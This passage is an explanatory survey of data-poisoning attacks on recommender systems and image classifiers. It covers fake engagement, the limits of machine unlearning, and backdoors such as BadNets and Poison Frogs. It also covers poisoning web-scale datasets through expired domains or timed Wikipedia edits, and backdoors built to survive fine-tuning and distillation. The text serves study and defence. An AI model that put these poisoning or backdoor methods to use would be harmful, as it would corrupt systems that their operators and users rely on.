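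If X removed the engagement at a steady rate, about 81% of it survived each week. The decay model's *r* of 0.9 would leave 66% after four weeks, which is between the results for YouTube and VKontakte. But the platforms deleted only the fake engagement, so the deletions don't lower *r* for the genuine clicks that the attack attracted.

The likes a platform displays can differ from the likes used to train its recommender. A platform could leave a fake like on display but exclude it from training, or delete the like but keep using a model already trained on it.

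### Correcting counts and retraining

If a service ranks items by counts, it can correct the list by subtracting what the fake profiles added. In the invented service with four items, deleting the fake profile lowers the number of visitors that P and T share from one to zero, so their similarity falls from 0.25 to zero. If a service doesn't subtract the fake counts, the boost can remain after the data is deleted, as it did when Twitter counted deleted tweets towards its trends.

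Deleting the fake rows from the dataset doesn't remove their influence from a trained model, because they have already affected the vectors of many users and items. Retraining from scratch removes this influence by starting with fresh vectors and using only the remaining records. Continuing from the old model takes less computation, but further training then has to undo the effects of the fake data.

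Further training on the remaining records may do little to correct the model's vector for an obscure target item. In one common method, training compares each item a user clicked with a randomly chosen item the user did not click. In a catalogue of 10,000 items, an item without real clicks appears in only about one in 10,000 comparisons, so its vector may move back very slowly.

In *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation*, Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on TIGER, a generative recommender that writes a short code for the next item. They added 1% fake users to Amazon data, each promoting one target, and then deleted them all. The table shows how many percentage points the target's top-ten hit ratio was from its level in a model retrained from scratch.

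| Model | Beauty | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, before any clean-up | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Old model with further training | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Old model trained to forget the fakes, then repaired | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| NAU, the paper's own method | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| A model that never recommends the target | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Further training on the clean data removed little of the distortion for beauty products. For the other two datasets, it left the target further from its proper exposure than before the clean-up. The results varied widely between runs. A separate test used one beauty product of middling popularity, which the retrained model never recommended. Further training lowered that product's hit ratio only from 0.75% to 0.69%.

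But this repair was very quick. In a related test on the same dataset, further training took 0.3 seconds, compared with almost five hours for retraining from scratch. A service that updates its model every day for months might remove much more of the fake data's influence, unless new clicks on the promoted item kept renewing it.

Retraining also doesn't happen immediately. For *ERASE*, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) interviewed senior team leaders at European companies whose recommenders serve millions of users. The team leaders said that deletion requests took effect only at the next weekly or monthly retraining, which can itself take up to a day. Until then, the old model can keep showing the promoted item. In the decay model with *g* at 0.08, a clean-up in week five leaves about 313 genuine clicks that the attack caused, compared with about 446 if the clean-up happens in week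 nine.

### Unlearning without full retraining

Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of chosen data without retraining the whole model. *LEGO* (2025) distinguishes between exact methods, which aim for the same result as retraining from scratch, and approximate methods, which estimate the data's influence and adjust the model's parameters.

Exact methods for recommenders, such as RecEraser, split the training data into parts, train a model on each and combine the results. To delete one user's data, the service retrains only the model for that user's part. An attack can remove this advantage if its fake accounts end up in every part. If a service assigns 58 fake accounts at random to ten equal parts, there is about a 98% chance that every part contains at least one, in which case every model needs retraining. A split that groups similar accounts together could avoid this.

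Lubitzsch and colleagues left RecEraser out of the ERASE benchmark because its running time depends on the size of the training data. They tested seven approximate methods, and they tested the removal of fake data on six models that predict a shopper's next basket or the next item in a session. The fakes made up 1% of the interactions, and the methods removed 256 fake users at a time. In most experiments, at least one method matched the accuracy of a retrained model, but no method was reliable in every experiment. On data from an online shop, for example, SCIF, which estimates how the deleted records had changed the model and reverses that change, came within 0.02% of the retrained model's accuracy. A method that adds random noise and then repairs the model destroyed almost all of the model's accuracy.

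These scores measure overall accuracy, which is a poor indicator of whether the target still gets extra exposure. In the TIGER tests, the poisoned model for sports goods was already as accurate as the retrained one.

The TIGER tests also show that a clean-up can harm recommendations of other products. TIGER gives similar items codes that begin in the same way, so training it to forget one item can make it less likely to recommend the others. In a test on beauty products, one method kept 97% of the retrained model's accuracy overall, but only 87% for products whose codes began like the target's. A stronger version of the method kept only 73% for those products. The paper's own method avoided this loss by protecting items similar to the target.

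*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) compared eight approximate unlearning methods with retraining. The tests used an image classifier, ResNet-18, and a language model, GPT-2, but no recommender. The researchers gave each method every poisoned example and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training. None matched retraining across the different attacks.

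The simplest method Pawelczyk and colleagues used was to continue training on the remaining data. After an attack meant to lower the image classifier's overall accuracy, this further training raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining. It typically failed against attacks that planted a specific error. They suggest that poisoned examples move the model in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so training on clean data doesn't move it back. That would fit the result for TIGER, where further training kept the recommendations accurate but did not remove the boost.

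Most unlearning methods did well on a standard privacy test, which estimates whether a model was trained on a given example, but a more sensitive test found traces of the deleted data in the same models. *MUBox* (2025) found that how well unlearning removes poison from a ResNet-18 classifier depends on the type of attack.

Attackers can also target the clean-up. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes poisoned data that makes approximate unlearning so inaccurate that the operator has to retrain from scratch more often, which takes much more computation.

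### Clicks from real people

Even perfect unlearning may not restore a recommender to the state it would have reached without the attack. Let *X*<sub>attack</sub> be the genuine interactions that the service collected while the fakes were present, and *X*<sub>clean</sub> those it would have collected without them. Exact unlearning gives the operator

a model trained on *X*<sub>attack</sub>

but undoing the attack would require

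a model trained on *X*<sub>clean</sub>.

In the unlearning experiments, which use recorded data, removing the fake data leaves the same dataset that would have existed without the attack. On a live service, the remaining data also includes the interactions caused by the extra exposure the attack produced.

The operator could keep these interactions. Real people made them, and if those people liked the item, the interactions are genuine evidence of its appeal. But rival items never had the same chance to collect such evidence. The operator could instead discard every click on the item since the attack began, but this would also remove clicks the item would have received anyway. An item that needs some history to be recommended might then never be recommended again.

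A compromise is to give less weight to real users' clicks on the promoted item. Suppose the service showed an item 40,000 times during an attack and users clicked it 1,000 times. The operator trains a model without the fake data, applies it to the same visits, and estimates that the item would have been shown 10,000 times. If people click at the same rate either way, the item would have received about 250 clicks, so each actual click should count as a quarter of a click. The estimate becomes less reliable the longer the attack lasted, because a clean recommender would have shown people different lists and learned from their responses. Reweighting also can't reverse changes in people's tastes or the effects of what they told their friends.

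The Amazon study by He and colleagues comes close to tracking a ranking for weeks after deletion, since search positions held up for two months while Amazon was deleting many of the fake reviews. But deleting a review doesn't cancel the purchase behind it, so the study can't isolate the effect of the remaining genuine interactions. Lubitzsch and colleagues could isolate the effect of deletion in TIGER, but they measured it only once, immediately after the clean-up.

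Researchers could directly test whether an attack's effects outlast the fake data by using a CoSimRec run in which the fake accounts stop halfway, deleting the fakes at that point, and retraining from scratch. Any later difference from a matched run without the attack would come from the genuine interactions.

### Making a model harder to push

A defence that limits the first burst of exposure also limits the genuine clicks that follow, which are the hardest part to clean up. Adversarial training attempts this without identifying any fake accounts. During training, the service repeatedly works out which small change to the user and item vectors would do the most damage, and teaches the model to rank items well despite it. If θ stands for the vectors, training minimises

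*L*(θ) + λ*L*(θ + Δ)

Here *L* measures the ranking errors, Δ is the most damaging change within a size limit, and λ is the weight on the second term. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version called PamaCF, which sets a separate limit for each user and allows larger changes for users with longer vectors.

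Tests of the PamaCF defence covered matrix factorisation and two neural models, LightGCN and NeuMF, against four attacks with 1% fake users. On the Gowalla check-in data, the strongest attack on ordinary matrix factorisation put a target item in the top 50 for about 73 of 29,858 users. With PamaCF, that fell to about 24 users. On Yelp data, one attack kept 60% of its effect despite the defence.

Averaged over the matrix factorisation tests, PamaCF reduced the targets' hit ratio by about 49% compared with the best rival defence in each test, though the paper's summaries give this average as both 44.92% and 49.92%. PamaCF also improved ordinary recommendations. On unpoisoned Gowalla data, the share of users' held-out places that appeared in their top 20 recommendations rose from 11.35% to 13.48%.

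The attackers had no access to the model's structure or parameters, and none tailored an attack to PamaCF. Zhang, Cao and colleagues note that they did not test recommenders that learn from the order of a user's actions, which many shops and video services use. They also trained each model on fixed records, so their results don't show whether a smaller initial boost would fade or grow back.

### What defences cost

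A detector with low error rates can still flag many real users. Suppose a service has 100,000 real users and 1,000 fakes, and the detector performs as SemanticShield did on the clothing data. It would flag about 997 fakes and 510 real users, so about a third of the flagged accounts would be real. With only 100 fakes, about five in six flagged accounts would be real. SemanticShield's training also penalised missing a fake more heavily than flagging a real user. An operator could reduce the harm to real users by giving suspicious interactions less weight in training instead of closing the accounts.

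If a service held back new interactions until it had checked them, genuine hits would climb more slowly. On X, where the main feed drops posts after 48 hours, a post would leave the feed before a two-day check finished. CoSimRec's penalty for synchronised activity could also slow genuine hits.

Punishing items for receiving fake praise would create a new kind of attack, because a seller could buy obvious fakes for a rival's product and wait for the service to demote it. The TIGER study aimed to return an item to the exposure it would have without the fakes, and no lower. By that measure, NAU did no better than never recommending the target. An honest seller with many real customers could lose a lot from such a clean-up.

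If the service only removes the fake reviews, a dishonest seller who gets caught loses little more than the price of the attack and can try again. Evidence of who paid, such as the recruiting posts that He and colleagues found on Facebook, could help the service penalise the seller who organised the fraud without penalising other sellers whose products also received fake reviews.

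## How poisoning an image classifier differs

The operator of a poisoned recommender has to decide what to do about the genuine clicks that the attack caused. The operator of an image classifier, a model that assigns pictures labels such as "stop sign" or "frog", rarely has this problem. This is because the classifier learns from pictures that already have labels, and the labels it produces don't usually become training data.

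### Wrong labels, triggers and altered pictures

In the simplest attack, the attacker gives some training pictures the wrong label. If enough pictures of cats are labeled "dog", the classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and an operator who tests it on pictures with known labels can see the drop in accuracy.

A backdoor is harder to notice because the model gives the planted response only when its input contains a chosen trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted one in a model that recognises American traffic signs. They copied training pictures of stop signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. The trained model classified 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned model, so a routine test would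 not have revealed the attack. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Much simpler classifiers have the same weakness. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that backdoors worked 97% to 100% of the time on small images of handwritten digits and clothing. The backdoors lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points, while wrong labels without a trigger did visible damage.

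In both of these attacks, the attacker controls the labels. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed that this isn't necessary. Their attacker picks a target picture *t* that the classifier should get wrong, and a base picture *b* from the class it should be mistaken for. The poisoned picture is then

the picture *x* that minimises |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)|² + β|*x* − *b*|²

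Here *f*(*x*) is the list of numbers that the network computes for a picture just before its final layer. The first term makes the poisoned picture similar to the target inside the network. The second makes it look like the base picture to a person, and β sets the balance between the two. If the base is a dog, a person correctly labels the poisoned picture "dog". Training then shifts the boundary between the classes until the poisoned picture is on the dog side, and the target often ends up there too because it is close to the poisoned picture. A fake profile works similarly when it pulls an item's vector towards those of real users. The attacker could leave the picture online for somebody to collect.

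Shafahi and colleagues attacked a classifier that told dogs from fish, and one poisoned picture was enough to get the target picture misclassified in all 1,099 trials. Overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. But they trained only the network's last layer, which had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training pictures (1,801), so it could fit every picture exactly. When they trained all the layers of another network, the earlier layers adapted and separated the poisoned picture from the target. The attack then needed about 50 poisoned pictures, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and worked up to 60% of the time.

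### How much depends on the test

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) repeated four attacks under roughly their original conditions, then ran them in a common benchmark in which the victim trains a network from scratch on 50,000 small images, 500 of them poisoned. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Original conditions | Benchmark, trained from scratch |
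|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (the *Poison Frogs* method) | 92% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 2.7% |

The benchmark differs from the original tests in several ways, including letting the attacker alter each picture less. Schwarzschild and colleagues also changed the original conditions one at a time. A more common training algorithm, together with random flipping and cropping of the training pictures, reduced the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51%. Just mirroring the target picture reduced it to 7%, which suggests that the attack would rarely work on a real object seen from a new angle. When the victim's network had a different design from the one the attacker used, three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time.

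A newer attack, Witches' Brew, reached 26% in the from-scratch benchmark, so the low figures in the table reflect those four methods rather than a general immunity to poisoning. Attacks on recommender systems are similarly hard to compare.

Describing an attacker's budget as a share of the training data, as researchers usually do, can mislead. Schwarzschild and colleagues poisoned 1% of each dataset in a set of different sizes and found no consistent trend in how well the attacks worked. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether a language model was trained further on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. If fake profiles in recommender systems worked this way, a large service would be no safer than a small one.

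### Poison in pictures from the web

Developers now train many image models on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, far too many to check by hand. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could get poisoned pictures into such a dataset. Many of these datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the pictures again. Some of the sites have closed since the list was made, and anyone can buy their domain names and put new pictures at the old addresses.

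An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of links to about 400 million pictures, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains in ten such datasets and counted visitors without serving any pictures. In six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

To test the effect of poisoning, researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. They couldn't change the captions, so they used image addresses whose captions already named the wrong class. The attack changed the target picture's label 60% of the time.

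Wikipedia allows a different attack. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but developers train models on snapshots of the site. Wikipedia makes these twice a month and copies the pages in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page just before Wikipedia copies it. The edit then stays in that snapshot permanently, even if volunteers undo it on the site.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used expired domains to poison a dataset. They recommended publishing a digital fingerprint of each picture so that downloaders can reject any that have changed, and six of the ten datasets adopted this. The check also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing, because these alter the fingerprint too. About 183 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed within nine months, and the researchers found nothing malicious in a sample of the sites. The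 *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that any large dataset may contain hostile material.

A backdoor can arise without an attacker. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, in a web dataset of about three million pictures. They reconstructed a trigger from a model trained on this data. When they pasted it onto other pictures, it misled the model 92% of the time. A trigger from a public model trained on a larger dataset worked 99% of the time.

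The same researchers found that poisoned pictures tend to have few close neighbours in the model's internal space. They used this to remove the most suspicious 10% of a poisoned dataset and retrained the model from scratch. Most of the attacks they tested then succeeded less than 1% of the time.

### The two systems compared

The table compares a typical image classifier with a typical recommender.

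| | Image classifier | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Who can add training data? | The people who build the dataset and, if they use web pictures, anyone who can get a picture into their collection | Anyone who can open an account |
| Is there a correct answer to check against? | Usually, though an ordinary test misses a backdoor if no test picture contains the trigger | No, only a record of what users did with the items they came across |
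| Do outputs shape the next training set? | Usually not | Yes, because people click mostly on what they are shown |
| What counts as success for the attacker? | The wrong class for a picture | A higher rank than competing items |
| How often does the operator update the model? | Often only when releasing a new version | Anywhere from monthly to continuously |
| What does deleting the false data achieve? | Retraining from scratch removes its effect, if the operator has found all of it | Retraining from scratch removes its direct effect but leaves the genuine clicks it caused |

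An image classifier labels each picture independently, so a poisoned one will keep mislabelling a stop sign until somebody changes the model. A recommender ranks videos against each other, so a promoted video can lose its place without any defence as other videos become more popular.

If an attacker gets 1,000 poisoned pictures into an image classifier's training set, the set still contains 1,000 of them a year later, however many pictures the classifier has misclassified. If the developers delete them all and retrain from scratch, they get the model they would have had without the attack, apart from the randomness of training. In a recommender system, 1,000 fake clicks on a video may already have attracted genuine clicks, which remain after the operator deletes the fake ones.

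### Backdoors that survive further training

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so developers often fine-tune an existing base model, which means training it further on their own smaller dataset. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tested whether a backdoor survives this. They took a poisoned model trained on American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish ones. The new model correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. For a model without the backdoor, adding the trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. Part of the backdoor had survived in the layers they did not retrain.

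Training all the layers is often more effective at removing a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) trained a classifier on a series of tasks and planted a backdoor during the first. Three standard backdoors, including the one from *BadNets*, stopped working after two or three further tasks. They then designed backdoors that rely on the parts of the network that change least between tasks, and these continued to work. Ordinary updates therefore seem to remove many backdoors, but not those designed to withstand them.

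Shared base models could spread such a backdoor widely. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, note that one earlier attack fell from 99% success to zero when the victim fine-tuned every layer. Their own attack succeeded up to 97% of the time. In one test, the victim fine-tuned the model on a different collection of aerial photographs than the attacker had used. The trigger then made the model label 87% of the pictures that didn't show parking lots as "parking lot".

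This backdoor was mostly inactive when the attacker released the model, and fine-tuning on clean data activated it. Across the main tests, its success rate rose by an average of 57 percentage points during fine-tuning. So an attack's effect can grow after the attacker's last action, even without a feedback loop or new false data. But this attacker has to supply the base model and roughly guess the victim's task, which is much harder than adding a few pictures to a dataset.

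Attempts to clean an existing model can also fail. In distillation, developers train a new model to imitate the old one on clean pictures. This usually removes a backdoor because the trigger never appears in those pictures. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a trigger from patterns that occur in ordinary pictures, and their backdoor still worked more than 96% of the time after distillation (*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*).

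Other methods may only suppress a backdoor. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that after some clean-ups of a model that handles both pictures and text, 50 new poisoned examples restored the attack's high success rate. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) found that clean-up methods work much less well without high-quality clean data similar to the model's training data.

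Image classifiers can therefore stay poisoned for a long time, but in these cases the damage is in the model's weights. Developers can remove it if they have the resources to retrain from fresh weights on clean data.

### Classifiers that learn from their own labels

Some classifiers do have a feedback loop. In semi-supervised learning, developers label only a few of the pictures. The model guesses labels for the rest, trains on its more confident guesses, and repeats this as it improves.

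*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) showed how an attacker can exploit a model that trains on labels it assigns itself. The attacker adds a series of unlabelled pictures that change gradually from a correctly labelled example of one class into the target picture, which belongs to another. The model correctly labels the first picture and trains on that label. This makes it more likely to give the next picture the same label, and so on until it gives the target that label too, which is wrong.

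This attack worked with as little as 0.1% of the unlabelled pictures, while comparable attacks on labelled data needed about 1%. More accurate training methods were easier to attack. However, *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (2023) argues that well-designed self-training may help a model rely on sounder features and ignore a backdoor's trigger. The loop runs within a single training process, so deleting the attacker's pictures and retraining from scratch would remove its effects.

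A slower loop can run through the web. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider a model that suggests tags for people's photos. Some users post the photos with those tags, and the developers later collect them as training data. In each round, the dataset gains *m* photos with human tags and *k* with the model's tags. Suppose that the model is always more biased than its training data by an amount δ. The dataset's bias *B* stops changing when each new batch of photos is exactly as biased as the dataset:

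*B* = *k*(*B* + δ) / (*m* + *k*), which gives *B* = *k*δ/*m*

The model's own bias is then *B* + δ, or δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the bias can't exceed this level if the model adds at most δ. For example, if δ is one percentage point and the model tags four photos for every one that a person tags, the limit is five points. The loop amplifies the bias but can't increase it without limit as long as people keep adding their own tags.

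They did not study poisoning, but a similar calculation shows what might happen to 1,000 wrong tags. Suppose the model adds no bias of its own and repeats errors at the rate they occur in its training data. It then produces more wrong tags, but their share of all tags shrinks because people add correct ones. If the model supplies half of the new tags, the share halves each time the dataset quadruples. If it supplies nine in ten, the share halves only when the dataset has grown about a thousandfold, as in the urn where one click in ten was random.

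Deleting the original 1,000 wrong tags would leave the model's copies in the dataset, much as deleting fake clicks leaves the genuine ones they caused. The copies are easier to correct than the genuine clicks because a person can see from each photo that the tag is wrong, whereas a genuine click on a promoted video is a true record of what somebody did.

Taori and Hashimoto also assume that the model's tags don't influence which photos people take. A recommender's lists affect which items people see and click on, so an attack on one can change what data exists as well as how it is labelled.

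### Loops and open data

Poisoned data can lose its effect sooner in a recommender that quickly discounts old data than in an image dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found that people were still downloading a 2018 image dataset at least 29 times a month about four years later. Poisoned images in such a dataset could affect new models for years.

Some classifiers have a feedback loop much like a recommender's. Shafahi and colleagues mention a shop that wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. If the attack succeeds, those emails go to the spam folder, where few people open them. A filter that learns from what people open or rescue then gets little evidence that the emails were mislabeled, and deleting the poisoned examples would not supply the responses that users never had a chance to give.

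A recommender can also lack a feedback loop. If a shop trains one on purchases made before it showed any recommendations, deleting the fake purchases and retraining from scratch removes their effect, as it would for an image classifier. The important differences are therefore whether outsiders can add to a system's training data and whether its outputs influence the data it collects next, not whether it handles pictures or clicks. Open data collection makes it easier to insert poisoned data, and a feedback loop can make the effects persist after that data is deleted.
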